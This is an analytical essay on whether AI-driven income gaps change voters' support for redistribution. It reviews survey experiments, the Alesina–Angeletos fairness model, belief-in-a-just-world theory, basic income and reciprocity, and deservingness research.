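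People also need some idea of their risk to judge redistribution as insurance. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares current models of which occupations and sectors are vulnerable to AI and finds that their forecasts differ widely. Someone who can't tell whether their risk is 5 percent or 50 percent has no clear reason to vote for or against a tax on that basis. This uncertainty may be why public opinion has not settled. Many people fear for their jobs, but a majority seems optimistic about AI overall, and their answers change with how the question is framed.

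### Gaps caused by AI and gaps caused by something else

To test the fairness motive, researchers need to change what people believe about the origin of an income gap without changing their own prospects. Experiments that describe automation as unfair only partly do this. Golin and Rauh cite one by Jeffrey (2021), in which language that raised fairness concerns increased support for redistribution. Arntz and colleagues cite that experiment and later work by Jeffrey and Matakos (2024), and conclude that people may want more redistribution if they see automation's effects as unfair.

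This shows that a politician might win support by calling automation an injustice. It is weaker evidence of what people conclude on their own.

Vesely and Amaris (2025), in *AI-driven income inequality and preferences for redistribution*, came closer to a direct test. They ran a stated choice experiment in which 750 participants chose the income distribution they preferred from hypothetical options in various scenarios. The initial differences in income could be due to the use of AI in some scenarios but not in others. If participants cared only about the size of a gap, whether AI had caused it should not have affected their choices.

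Participants preferred more equal incomes in the scenarios with AI. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so they could not have searched the data for a result that suited them. But Vesely and Amaris describe the shift as "not dramatic" and conclude that on its own it gives no reason to rebuild the welfare state.

Freyer and Guenther's spectators removed about 80 percent of an inequality due to chance but only 5 percent of one due to effort. If Vesely and Amaris's participants had thought of AI incomes as lottery winnings and of other incomes as wages for hard work, their choices should have changed by a similarly large amount. They did not, so participants evidently did not see the incomes that way.

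Most people probably think that any large income contains some luck and some effort. As a rough illustration, suppose someone thinks a fraction q of a gap is due to luck and applies Freyer and Guenther's two percentages to the two parts. She then wants to remove

80q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 75q

percent of the gap. If she thinks an ordinary gap is half luck, she removes 42.5 percent of it. If she thinks AI raises the luck to 60 percent, she removes 50. A modest shift towards equality is therefore what we should expect from people who think AI makes incomes a little more arbitrary. It would take a much larger change of mind about luck to produce a large one.

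However, the AI penalty, rather than luck, could explain the shift if participants gave people less credit for a high income that came from using AI. They would then be objecting to what the winners did rather than to what happened to the losers. Someone who thinks Vera's successful competitors merely pressed a button, for example, may want to tax them without feeling any particular sympathy for her.

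A third possibility is that the word "AI" reminded some participants of their own jobs. They were choosing between distributions for an imaginary society, so the desire to insure themselves should have mattered less than in Golin and Rauh's experiment, but personal worries may still have affected their answers.

I am also less sure than Vesely and Amaris that a small shift means little for policy. Their experiment measures how much the cause of a gap matters, but AI might also make gaps larger. Someone who wants to close two-fifths of any income gap would close $20,000 of a $50,000 gap and $80,000 of a $200,000 gap. If AI widened the gap, she would support much larger transfers even though her idea of fairness had not changed.

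### Support from people who feel safe

Studying people with little fear for their own jobs helps separate the motives for wanting redistribution, because they have little reason to want it as insurance. Haslberger and colleagues, however, expected that seeing what ChatGPT could do would make people worry more about their jobs and so want more help from the government. In July 2023 they asked 1,041 British adults of working age to improve a badly written email, judge which of two texts was more persuasive and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

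About 19 percent of the participants who worked without ChatGPT thought AI or another machine was likely to take their job within five years, and the figure was no higher among those who used it. The users were 9 percentage points more likely to think that people like them would benefit from AI, and 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity.

Yet they placed themselves a third of a point further left than the other group did on a scale from 0 to 10. Their support for government training programmes was also 0.21 points higher than the other group's 4.13 on a five-point scale. Support for guaranteed jobs and for a decent living standard for the unemployed rose by less than 0.15 points each, and chance could more easily explain those two results.

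Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others would suffer through no fault of their own. That would be close to a fairness motive, but the survey did not ask about fairness, so the motive might also be concern for people in need. The researchers also proposed this explanation after the results were in, and the predictions they had registered in advance were about fear.

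I think another possible explanation is that ChatGPT's answers changed some participants' views about the welfare state directly. The two texts they compared argued for and against a basic income, and someone using ChatGPT could have asked it which was more persuasive. The experiment would then show that a chatbot can influence people's politics, rather than that seeing AI at work makes them more generous.

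Men and women also responded in opposite ways, which is a reason not to rely too much on the averages. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for helping the unemployed by about 0.3 points and lowered women's by about the same amount. Two-thirds of the participants were men, so a balanced sample might have shown no average change. In the version published a year later, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) make the narrower claim that exposure to AI strengthens support for policies that help people into work. Training is one such policy, and it reduces the incomes of people who gain from AI only through the taxes that pay for it.

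University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) suggests that the pattern may not last, because the data come from a time when companies had hardly begun to use these tools. It notes that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and it becomes clearer who loses. People who now support training for others might then want unemployment benefits for themselves.

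A later, larger experiment also found that thinking about AI can raise support for redistribution among people who have just heard good news about it. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They showed some respondents a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene, and the optimistic one made them 2.6 points less likely. But all three statements slightly raised support for redistribution, by similar amounts.

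Fear for one's job does not seem to be the whole explanation, since the optimistic statement had this effect. Some participants may have reasoned, without fear or a sense of injustice, that a country made richer by machines can afford to share more. However, Battiston and colleagues used a loose definition of redistribution that included minimum wages and lower taxes on labour, along with basic income and higher unemployment benefits. Someone who chose a higher minimum wage may have wanted employers to pay more, rather than the government to transfer money between people.

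### From survey answers to political action

Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people had read or tried something, but Arntz and colleagues surveyed participants again later and found that the change in beliefs about automation had not faded. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public, but beliefs about unemployment are not the same as support for redistribution, which the same information had moved in opposite directions. Workers who see one alarming figure in a survey will also see much other news before the next election.

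People also do much less about AI than they say they will. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose a petition about AI and automation and gave them a link to sign it on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent of the sample did. Some who didn't sign may have cared about the issue but disliked signing in public, or been tired after a long survey. Voting is private and most people already do it habitually, so the gap between what people say and how they vote could be smaller.

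Participants who read the optimistic or the balanced statement about AI were about 3 percentage points less willing to sign any petition, and the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing. The statements also drew people away from the more extreme petitions. Among those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, which combined support for the technology with protection for workers. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties said so little about AI, since a party gains little from raising an issue that leaves its supporters calmer and closer to its opponents.

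Voters who do blame technology for their losses may still not reward a candidate who promises to help. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Borwein and colleagues (2024), which found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates willing to protect workers the way moving jobs abroad did. When jobs move abroad, voters have someone to be angry with. Golin and Rauh discuss some research suggesting that workers who lose out to machines blame immigrants and foreign workers instead. These workers might vote for a party that promises to limit immigration, whatever its plans for taxes.

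This may be why places and workers hit by earlier automation often moved towards the populist right, even where those parties did not want a larger welfare state. Jacobs calls this a puzzle for theories based on income alone, and suggests that the voters had also lost status and a sense of purpose, which transfers don't replace. It isn't clear that AI will have the same effect. In Jacobs's survey, expecting AI to take one's job had no clear relationship with intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party, and Lall found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI supported the populist right less.

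People who worry more about automation may also take less part in politics. Golin and Rauh found that bad news about automation made workers less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, while good news made them more likely to. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that a team from Munich and Vienna found that people who believe AI destroys more jobs than it creates become less satisfied with democracy and less inclined to join political debates about technology. If this disengagement extends to voting, a worker like Vera could become more convinced that the government should redistribute income but less likely to vote for a party that would do it.

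## How beliefs about luck and effort turn into tax policy

If voters decided that AI had made incomes less deserved, how much tax would they vote for? Alesina and Angeletos built the best-known economic model of this choice in *Fairness and Redistribution* (2005). They wanted to explain why European governments redistribute far more than the US government, although incomes before tax are more unequal in the United States. If voters cared only about their own incomes, more inequality should lead to more redistribution. Perhaps Americans and Europeans disagreed about whether the rich had earned their money, since 60 percent of Americans thought the poor could become rich if they just tried hard enough, compared with 29 percent of Europeans.

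### A tax that can't tell luck from effort

In the model, a person's income before tax is

y = A[αk + (1 − α)e] + η

where A is her talent, k is what she invests early in life (such as years of training), e is her later effort and η is luck. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the early investment matters. Everything except η counts as fair income. Talent therefore counts as earned, which Mulligan would accept and Rawls would not. Luck includes income from corruption and other activities that benefit nobody else.

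The government taxes all income at the rate τ and pays the money back in equal amounts, so each person can spend

c = (1 − τ)y + τȳ

where ȳ is average income. People care about their own spending and dislike hard work. They also dislike injustice, Ω, which is the average squared gap between what people get and what they deserve. This works out as

Ω = τ² × Var(fair income) + (1 − τ)² × Var(luck)

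where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely incomes are spread. The first part is the injustice of taking money from people who earned it. The second is the injustice of the luck that the tax leaves in place. The government sees only total income, so it can't reduce one without increasing the other.

If incomes were fixed and voters cared only about fairness, they would choose the tax that makes Ω smallest:

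τ = Var(luck) / [Var(fair income) + Var(luck)]

The fairest tax rate equals luck's share of the variance in income. Suppose effort, including training and talent, accounts for 80 units of variance and luck for 20. Without a tax, Ω is 20. A 100 percent tax raises it to 80, because people who worked harder get nothing extra for it. The fairest rate, 20 percent, lowers Ω to 16.

Now suppose AI makes some people very rich because of shares they own, which adds 60 units of variance unrelated to the rest. The preferred tax depends on how voters regard those shares:

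| How voters see the AI fortunes | Variance from effort | Variance from luck | Preferred tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI fortunes yet | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| All luck | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Half luck, half earned | 110 | 50 | 31% |
| All earned | 140 | 20 | 12.5% |

The same fortunes can more than double the tax rate voters prefer or cut it by over a third, depending on how voters explain them. Voters who think the owners earned their money by taking risks want a lower rate than before, because a tax now takes more from people who deserve what they have. If voters attribute a fifth of the new variance to luck, the preferred rate stays at 20 percent, because luck already accounted for a fifth of the variance. The modest shift Vesely and Amaris found suggests that most people are between the two extremes.

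The calculation leaves out the fact that people with high salaries also tend to own more shares. Including it would add a term to the formula for the correlation between earned and lucky income.

AI could also raise luck's share without making anyone rich. If software can do most of a job, a careful worker may earn little more than a careless one. If the variance from effort fell from 80 to 40 while the variance from luck stayed at 20, luck's share would rise from a fifth to a third, and so would the preferred tax.

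### How a tax can justify itself

So far the tax has not changed how hard anyone works. In the full model, each person chooses

k = (1 − τₑ)Aβ and e = (1 − τ)Aβ

where τₑ is the tax she expects while she is young, τ is the one she later faces and β is her willingness to work. Luck does not depend on the tax. When the tax turns out as expected, fair income is proportional to 1 − τ, and its variance to (1 − τ)².

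This creates a feedback loop. If AI fortunes lead voters to raise the tax from 20 to 50 percent and people come to expect it, the variance from effort falls from 80 to about 31. The variance from luck is 80, so luck's share rises from 50 to 72 percent. Voters who cared only about fairness would then want a tax of 72 percent, which would discourage effort further.

The feedback can also keep taxes low. When people expect to keep most of what they earn, the talented and hard-working train for longer and work more, so their effort explains most of the inequality and a low tax seems fair. If people expect high taxes instead, they have less reason to train or work more, so luck explains most of the remaining inequality and high taxes seem fair. Two societies with the same talents, luck and idea of fairness can therefore end up with different tax levels, and voters in each can be right about what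 causes inequality in their own country.

Alesina and Angeletos illustrate this with an example in which voters also consider the output lost because of taxes. With their numbers, the model has two stable tax rates, 20 and 80 percent. At the lower rate, effort accounts for 80 units of variance and luck for 20, as above. At the higher rate, luck still accounts for 20 units but effort for only 5. A country ends up at 80 percent if people initially expect a tax above about 67 percent, and at 20 percent if they expect less.

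If AI fortunes add 5 units of luck to this example, the lower tax rises from 20 to about 30 percent, though luck's share would have reached only 24 percent if effort had stayed the same. With more than about 7 extra units, the low-tax outcome disappears. With all 60, the only stable tax is about 93 percent. Alesina and Angeletos chose their example to illustrate the mechanism, not to match any real economy, so these numbers are not a forecast. But they show how a small change in where fortunes come from could have a large effect on tax policy if taxes strongly affect how much people work.

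The feedback works only if taxes reduce earned income more than they reduce lucky income. If a high tax also discouraged people from building AI systems or investing in them, the 60 units would shrink too, and the tax would rise less.

Alesina and Angeletos also consider a version with inheritance, in which each generation starts with what its parents left, and a bequest is fair to the extent that it reflects the talent and effort of earlier generations. The nephew with the transcription servers would deserve them if his aunt had bought them with money she earned from her work, but not if she had won them in a lottery. How fair today's wealth seems depends on the luck and taxes of every earlier generation. AI fortunes made now could still affect what voters think of taxes decades later, when the founders' grandchildren own them.

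But the model's measure of fairness can give results that are hard to accept. Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in a comment on *Fairness and Redistribution*, found that the model allows several tax rates even when there is no luck. In their example, the tax can be about 20, 80 or 99 percent. If everyone expects a very high tax, hardly anyone invests, so there is little earned income that voters would think it unfair to take. By that measure, a tax of 100 percent is perfectly fair in a world without luck, because nobody works and so nobody deserves anything.

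Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013) replied, in a paper also titled *Fairness and Redistribution*, that the example depends on a second mechanism, in which a voter who is poorer than average gains from the tax. Without that selfish motive, only luck can produce more than one outcome. They accepted another criticism, that the voter with average luck and middling talent need not decide the election, and showed that the main result survives in a different model of voting. The feedback between luck and taxes therefore remains possible. But a country's high taxes don't prove that its voters think the rich were lucky, since those voters might support the taxes for their own gain.

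Data from real countries only partly fit the theory. Among 29 countries, those where more people attributed success to luck spent more on social programmes. A country whose average answer was 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 spent about 3 percentage points more of its GDP on them. This does not establish whether beliefs determine spending or spending determines beliefs, and in the model each affects the other. The model can also explain why a country with more inequality might believe more strongly in merit, though Ehmes and Gangl found no such pattern.

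### Reasons to believe that effort pays

Voters in that model know how much luck matters. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Belief in a Just World and Redistributive Politics* (2006), instead assume that people may want to believe something whether or not it is true. They describe Maria, a poor cleaner interviewed by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild. Maria wonders whether executives who sit at a desk all day deserve $60,000 a year, then quickly decides that they may have a lot of writing to do.

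In their model, a person succeeds with probability π + θe, where π reflects her family background, e is her effort and θ is how much effort improves her chances. She is not sure how large θ is. She also has limited willpower, so work seems harder when the time comes to do it than when she planned it. If it seems 25 percent harder, she works a fifth less than she planned. If she also believes that effort pays 25 percent more than it does, she works as much as she planned.

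An exaggerated belief in effort can therefore be useful, and parents have a similar reason to teach it to their children. It also has a cost, because people have to ignore evidence, avoid certain conversations or risk their children finding out the truth. They keep up the belief only if the benefit is greater than the cost. In the model, the benefit is proportional to

[(1 − τ)Xθ]²

where X is what success pays. If AI halves what a trained translator can earn, the benefit of believing that effort pays falls to a quarter, while ignoring the bad news is as hard as ever. More translators will then admit that training no longer pays. They will want higher taxes, and higher taxes make the belief less useful still. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the Great Depression had this kind of effect, changing attitudes to wealth and poverty for much longer than the slump itself lasted.

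AI could also do the opposite. If people who are good at using AI earn twice as much as before, the benefit quadruples, so parents have more reason to tell their children that hard work will pay off. Poorer voters who expect to work hard also want lower taxes, because a tax now costs them more. Bénabou and Tirole made this argument about rising returns to education and found that such a change could remove the high-tax outcome.

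How useful it is to believe in effort depends on Xθ, the product of the size of the prizes and the effectiveness of effort in winning them. Suppose AI makes the prizes four times as large but effort only half as effective. The product doubles, so believing in effort becomes more useful even though effort does less to determine who succeeds. People's belief that the rich earned their money could therefore grow stronger while becoming less accurate.

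*Misperceiving economic success* (2025) offers some evidence that success changes beliefs. In this large US survey experiment, economic rewards led people to attribute success more to effort and less to luck, and these beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted. Successful people also preferred not to learn the real reasons for success. This suggests that people who get rich from AI may sincerely believe they earned it. They may believe this simply because they want to feel that they deserve their money, since they no longer need motivation to try.

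The belief that effort pays also affects how people judge the poor. Bénabou and Tirole use probability to work out how often an observer should blame poverty on laziness. Suppose 10 percent of people make no effort, and nine in ten of them end up poor. If one in ten hard workers also ends up poor, half of all poor people made no effort. If AI raises the share of hard workers who end up poor to four in ten, only a fifth of the poor made no effort. An observer who still believes that hard work nearly always pays will continue to assume that half of them made none.

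### Whose beliefs affect what they want

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, voters care only about their own income and effort, so those who believe that effort pays want lower taxes. Alesina and Angeletos instead assume that voters accept rewards for effort but object to rewards for luck. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, tested whether everyone holds this view. Each of 1,975 Americans acted as a spectator twice, once when luck had decided which worker got the money and once when productivity had. From each person's two decisions, Harrs and Sterba classified about half as meritocrats, 12 percent as egalitarians and 5 percent as libertarians. The remaining third fitted none of these types.

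Harrs and Sterba then asked the same people whether success and poverty in the United States came from merit or luck, and how much they supported policies such as universal health care and higher unemployment benefits. Among meritocrats, each extra point of belief in merit on a ten-point scale was associated with about 0.24 standard deviations less support for redistribution. The relationship was about half as strong among egalitarians. Meritocrats who attributed outcomes to luck wanted as much redistribution as egalitarians, while those who attributed them to merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians. The same pattern appeared among 10,366 people in five European countries.

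These are correlations, and political views explain part of them. When Harrs and Sterba compared people with similar positions on the left-right scale, the relationship among meritocrats weakened by nearly half. Surprisingly, libertarians' views on redistribution were related to their beliefs about merit at least as strongly as meritocrats' views were. This could be chance, since the American sample included only 104 libertarians.

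If the theory is roughly right, meritocrats who decided that AI fortunes come from luck would change their preferred tax rate a lot, while other people who decided the same would change theirs much less. Meritocrats could still decide a vote on a single tax rate, because egalitarians would be at one end and libertarians at the other, so the voter in the middle might well be a meritocrat.

The effect of these beliefs on support for redistribution may also depend on income. Pañeda-Fernández, Kamphorst and colleagues (2026), in *The relevance of meritocratic beliefs for redistributive preferences increases with income*, used a survey of several countries and an experimental game that varied both players' income and how fair the game seemed. They found that the poor wanted more redistribution however meritocratic they thought society was, while the rich were more willing to redistribute if they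 doubted that incomes were fair. On this evidence, Vera's opinion of AI fortunes would matter less to her vote once she had lost her clients, because she would want help either way. Joan still has money to lose, so her opinion would affect her vote more.

Harrs and Sterba found no such difference between income groups. The gap between meritocrats who believed in luck and those who believed in merit was 1.18 standard deviations among people with household incomes below $75,000 and 1.20 among people with higher incomes. The result was similar when they compared households below $35,000 with those above $100,000.

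The two studies addressed somewhat different questions. Harrs and Sterba's comparison covers only meritocrats, while Pañeda-Fernández and colleagues looked at rich and poor people in general. The game also gave players different incomes, which may have made self-interest more obvious than a question about health care does. It is therefore unclear whether changing poor people's minds about merit would change how they vote.

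### Taxing the rich and helping the poor

A single tax rate also hides the fact that voters often judge the rich and the poor separately. They can think the rich were lucky without thinking the poor were unlucky. Fong and Poutvaara (2019), in *Redistributive Politics with Target-Specific Beliefs*, found that 42 percent of Americans in a 1998 Gallup survey gave different reasons for wealth and poverty.

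Beliefs about the rich and beliefs about the poor mainly affect different policies. People who thought the rich had been lucky were more likely to support taxes on the rich, while people who thought the poor had been unlucky were more likely to support transfers to them. Each belief predicted support for its own policy better than support for the other. A preliminary analysis of German data from 2014 gave the same result. In an earlier experiment, people could give real money to welfare recipients. Their beliefs about the poor predicted how much they gave, while their beliefs about the rich made no significant difference.

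News about AI fortunes could therefore make voters want higher taxes on AI owners without making them more generous to Vera. They might want the money spent on schools or on reducing the national debt. Voters could also sympathise with Vera and still think that the founder of a translation company deserved their fortune. Harrs and Sterba's survey suggests that it is common to hold both of these latter views. Some 68 percent of their American participants thought hard work was the main cause of success, and about 60 percent thought most poor people had been unlucky, so at least 28 percent must have believed both.

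In Fong and Poutvaara's model, people at the bottom can try for a middle income, and those who try and fail deserve help. Rich voters who care about fairness may prefer high taxes on middle incomes, so that fewer people try and the rich feel no duty to support those who don't. AI could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. If it makes middle-income jobs scarce, people may stop training for them, and voters may conclude that those people don't deserve help.

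Some voters may oppose taxing the rich for a reason unrelated to merit. According to trickle-down economics, money left with the rich eventually benefits everyone else, for example by creating jobs. AI companies could use this argument even if their owners had simply been lucky. Brunetti, Grimalda and Marino (2025), in *Trickle-Down Economics, Merit, and Redistribution*, tested how much this argument influences people. They asked 1,200 Americans from the poorest fifth of the population and 1,146 from the richest fifth to divide money between two real people. One, an entrepreneur earning more than $100,000 a year, had received $50. The other earned less than $10,000 a year and had received $1.

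The researchers varied what participants knew about the entrepreneur and the poorer person. The entrepreneur employed either more than 1,000 people or fewer than five, obtained more than 180 patents a year or none, gave thousands of dollars to charity or almost nothing, and had founded the business or inherited it. Both people worked either more than ten hours a day or fewer than six.

Whether the entrepreneur had created jobs or inventions made hardly any difference to how much participants took from them. Only poor participants let entrepreneurs keep more if they had made donations. The entrepreneur's working hours mattered more than jobs, inventions or donations, and the poorer person's hours mattered most. Rich and poor participants made similar choices, which gives some support to Harrs and Sterba's view that both groups care about merit, although neither group's own money was at stake.

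The experiment tests whether people reward entrepreneurs for being useful. It is a weaker test of whether they fear the effects of higher taxes, because taking part of a $50 windfall won't make anyone close a business. Brunetti and colleagues cite a survey by the economist Stefanie Stantcheva in which 31 percent of Americans thought that higher taxes on the wealthy would hurt the economy. But when Stantcheva showed people a video about the economic costs of taxation, it did not significantly change how much redistribution they wanted.

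If voters judge AI fortunes as these participants did, a founder will gain more sympathy by working long hours than by inventing something useful. They would also give weight to the poorer person's hours, which is a bigger problem for people whose work AI takes over. Vera may work five hours a day because she has no more manuals to translate, and someone who knows only her hours could easily think she doesn't want to work.

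## Basic income and the objection that it is unearned

A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. Under one, Vera, Joan and the nephew who inherited the transcription servers would all get the same payment. Many people object that none of the three has done anything to earn it. Supporters often answer that AI will soon leave most people unable to earn a living, so it makes no sense to demand that they do.

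### A world without enough work

Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, calls this answer the "UBI-after-work argument", where UBI stands for universal basic income. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation will make most human work superfluous.
2. Society should support the workers it no longer needs.
3. So some of the gains from automation should pay for a basic income.

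Nieswandt rejects the first premise because she thinks automation gives owners a reason to produce more rather than to employ fewer people. In her example, 100 workers at a shoe factory each make 20 pairs in an eight-hour shift, or 2,000 pairs a day in total. Then a robot becomes available that can do half the work on each shoe. The owner could halve everyone's hours on full pay or dismiss half the workers, and still make 2,000 pairs. But if the owner keeps everyone on full shifts and buys each worker a robot, the factory makes 4,000 pairs, which is the most profitable choice as long as people will buy the extra shoes.

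Competition also keeps firms from shortening the working day. Workers who owned their factory might prefer free time to profit, but they would pay twice as much in wages per unit as their rivals and eventually go out of business. Nieswandt points out that the average American worker produces about five times as much as in 1947, yet most employees still report working at least forty hours a week. She credits strikes and laws, rather than machines, for the reductions in hours that did happen, such as the eight-hour day.

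Her example depends on a robot that still needs a worker beside it. If a second robot could add the finishing touches, the owner would get the same 4,000 pairs from 200 robots and no workers. Nieswandt thought this unlikely because AI researchers seemed to agree that neural networks would only ever do narrow, repetitive tasks. That view is out of date, since software can now do most of what Vera trained to do. Buyers can also run out of uses for a product, as Nieswandt accepts. For example, a lift needs only one manual in each language, however cheap translation becomes.

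The first premise is therefore a forecast that could come true. Even then, Nieswandt thinks the argument would change less than its supporters expect. If a few people owned all the robots, they would have to finance the entire basic income that let everyone else buy shoes, so she remarks that they might as well give the shoes away.

### Gifts and property

Nieswandt argues that the UBI-after-work argument accepts popular ideas about merit. Her point differs from the view that these ideas are an obstacle to basic income that mass automation would remove.

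People get income mainly from work, from capital and from the government. Nieswandt describes both shareholders and benefit claimants as living off other people's work. But most people regard dividends as the shareholder's property, and benefits as a kind of charity that only those with no other option may accept.

The argument for a universal basic income once machines have replaced most workers leaves both attitudes in place. It justifies the payments by former workers' need, as welfare programmes already do, and doesn't challenge the machine owners' right to all the income from their machines. It makes a means test unnecessary only because nearly everyone would pass one.

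If AI replaced human workers on a mass scale, the complaint that basic income recipients could be working instead would no longer hold. But a basic income would still look like a gift from people who own machines to people who don't, and donors can decide to give less. That risk matters most to people with no other income, who could not go back to work if the payment shrank.

The complaint about idleness could also grow louder before it goes away. If AI displaces 20 of every 100 workers, the other 80 will fund payments to those 20, to one another and to people who never wanted a job. A worker who pays more in tax than she gets back can easily think of someone she thinks should be working. Once AI has displaced 80 of every 100, few people will know anyone who could easily find a job, and most of the money will have to come from owners of capital.

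Anyone who defends a basic income as more than a gift needs a different second premise, that people already have a claim to part of what the machines produce. Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, suggested a basis for this claim in a reply to a post by the progressive polling organisation Data for Progress. Santens argued that everyone's work went into the data used to train AI, so "We all deserve our share." On this view the payment is closer to overdue wages than to charity. But people contributed very unequally to the training data, so the argument doesn't obviously support equal payments. A translator who has published thousands of pages could claim more than someone who never wrote anything.

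### Those who can contribute should

Philosophers usually call the complaint about unearned money the reciprocity objection. It holds that people who share in what others produce should contribute something in return if they can. This is a weaker demand than desert, because it doesn't require anyone's income to match their contribution. John Rawls gave the best-known example when he wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and are not entitled to public funds.

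The reply that nobody can owe work that does not exist seems right, but it excuses only people who cannot move into other work. Vera, at 58, may have no realistic way into another trade, while a 25-year-old translator could qualify as a lift mechanic in four years. A basic income would pay both of them, whether or not the younger one tried to retrain.

A shortage of work may also call for sharing it. Suppose a town has 4,000 hours of useful work a week and 200 people who can do it. Half of them could work forty hours each while the rest do none, or everyone could work twenty. Someone who cares about reciprocity should prefer the second arrangement, because it gives everyone a chance to contribute and a reason to expect others to contribute too. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes recommended spreading the remaining work widely, though he worried more that people would not know what to do with their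 leisure.

In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued that the objection also applies to people with jobs. When more people want good jobs than can have them, a job is a valuable asset, and whoever holds one has more than an equal share of such assets. A surfer who never applies for a job leaves it to someone else. Van Parijs therefore proposed taxing the economic rent that this scarcity adds to wages and paying the money out to everyone.

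Automation could strengthen this argument at first by making the remaining good jobs scarcer and more valuable. But a transcriber who earns $5 an hour doesn't have one of those jobs. If most jobs become like hers, there will be little in wages to tax, and supporters of basic income will have to explain why the owners of machines should pay for it.

The reciprocity objection also applies to more people than its supporters usually mention. The nephew with the transcription servers could work but instead lives on what other people make. If taking without giving is unfair, it should be unfair whether dividends or taxes pay for it. Defending his dividends on the grounds that his aunt left him the servers replaces reciprocity with entitlement, and a legislature could entitle Vera to a basic income by passing a law. To accept his entitlement and reject hers, one needs a theory like Nozick's, in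 which property rights come before anything a legislature decides.

Much existing social insurance is based on reciprocity, since people qualify for it through their work. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), American programmes are designed for someone who spends forty years with one employer and needs support only in retirement or during short interruptions. They offer nothing to gig and contract workers during a longer change of career. Vera, a freelancer, could have contributed for decades and still get no help while she retrains.

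In 1996 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise, which he called a participation income. The government would pay everyone who works, looks for work, studies, volunteers or cares for someone. This would meet the reciprocity objection without requiring a paid job, and it would exclude few people other than those who choose a life of leisure. But officials would have to check, for example, whether people were really caring for their parents, and avoiding such checks is one of the main attractions of a basic income.

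### Losing the chance to contribute

Some people will worry more about workers who can no longer contribute than about surfers who refuse to. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns ask what people would lose if machines did most paid and unpaid work. They count anything that meets other people's needs as work, which includes looking after a sick parent but not jogging.

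Work can provide five benefits: income, skills, community, meaning and social contribution. The first four are connected with work only because we have arranged society that way and spend so much of our time working. A basic income could replace wages, and someone with a gift for languages could keep developing it by translating poems that nobody needs. But if work is defined as doing useful things for others, no hobby can replace it as a way to contribute to society.

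How bad this loss would be depends on why contributing matters. If it matters because other people need things, it should matter less once machines supply them, and Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think it might lose its importance for justice. That would not comfort someone who wants other people to need her. The government could not help her much by inventing a job, because once she found out that a machine could do the work better for almost nothing, she might feel that she was digging holes and refilling them.

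Althorpe and Finneron-Burns also expect much care work to remain, because a lot of it depends on one person's feelings for another. They argue that fairness would require people to share its burdens equally. If a town needs 3,000 hours of such care a week and has 1,000 adults able to provide it, each would owe three hours. A basic income without this duty would probably leave the work to the people who do most of it now. So people could still have a duty to contribute in a world with hardly any jobs, but their income would no longer depend on fulfilling it.

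### How people decide who should get help

People seem to use a handful of cues, which researchers call deservingness criteria, to decide who should receive public help. *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the five that appear most often in this research. People are more willing to help someone who could not have prevented the problem (control), who is grateful and cooperative (attitude), who has contributed to society or will do so (reciprocity), who belongs to their own group (identity), and who badly needs the money (need). According to one influential study, Europeans broadly agree that the elderly deserve help most, followed by the sick and disabled, the unemployed and finally immigrants.

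Suppose Ruth, who is 48 and has a business degree, loses her job handling insurance claims when her employer gives the work to an AI system. She did nothing to cause this, and she has paid taxes for 25 years, so people should find her deserving on control and reciprocity. Her need is less obvious, because people may assume that she has savings and will soon find other work. Whether they see her as one of their own depends on who is judging. Their view of her attitude depends on what she does next. If she signs up for a course, she will seem cooperative. If she says that machines have ended her kind of work and that she wants a share of the profits, she may seem ungrateful even if she is right.

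As AI spreads, people may be quicker to decide that someone without work had control over their situation. Nobody could blame Ruth for failing to predict in 2001 what software would do to insurance. But a student who chooses the same career today has seen the news about AI, and people may later say he should have known better. If no insurer ever hires him, he will also have no history of contributions.

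A basic income ignores all five criteria. Supporters like this because no official has to decide whether Ruth is grateful enough. But sympathy for Ruth is not necessarily a reason to support a basic income. Someone may think she deserves help because she lost her job through no fault of her own, but that alone is not a reason to send money to Joan, who still has a job.

### Less sympathy for graduates

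Diessner and colleagues studied how a worker's college degree affects other people's willingness to help them after a job loss. In October 2024 they showed 3,916 Americans pairs of imaginary workers who had recently lost full-time jobs paying about $60,000 a year. Respondents chose which of the two should get more government income assistance. The workers differed in age, gender, their parents' social class and whether they had a degree.

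Among the half of respondents who read nothing before choosing, a degree reduced a worker's chance of getting the extra help by 10 percentage points, roughly from 55 percent to 45. Family background mattered more. Workers with upper-class parents were about 20 points less likely to get the help than those with middle-class parents, and about 40 points less likely than those with lower-class parents, although all had earned the same salary.

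Need seems to have mattered more to respondents than control. If control had mattered more, they might have blamed workers without degrees for not preparing themselves for the modern economy. The penalty for having a degree was more than twice as large among people who strongly believed that graduates find new jobs easily. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs only after respondents had chosen whom to help, so some people may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. Resentment of graduates can't fully explain the penalty, because respondents with degrees also preferred to help the worker without one.

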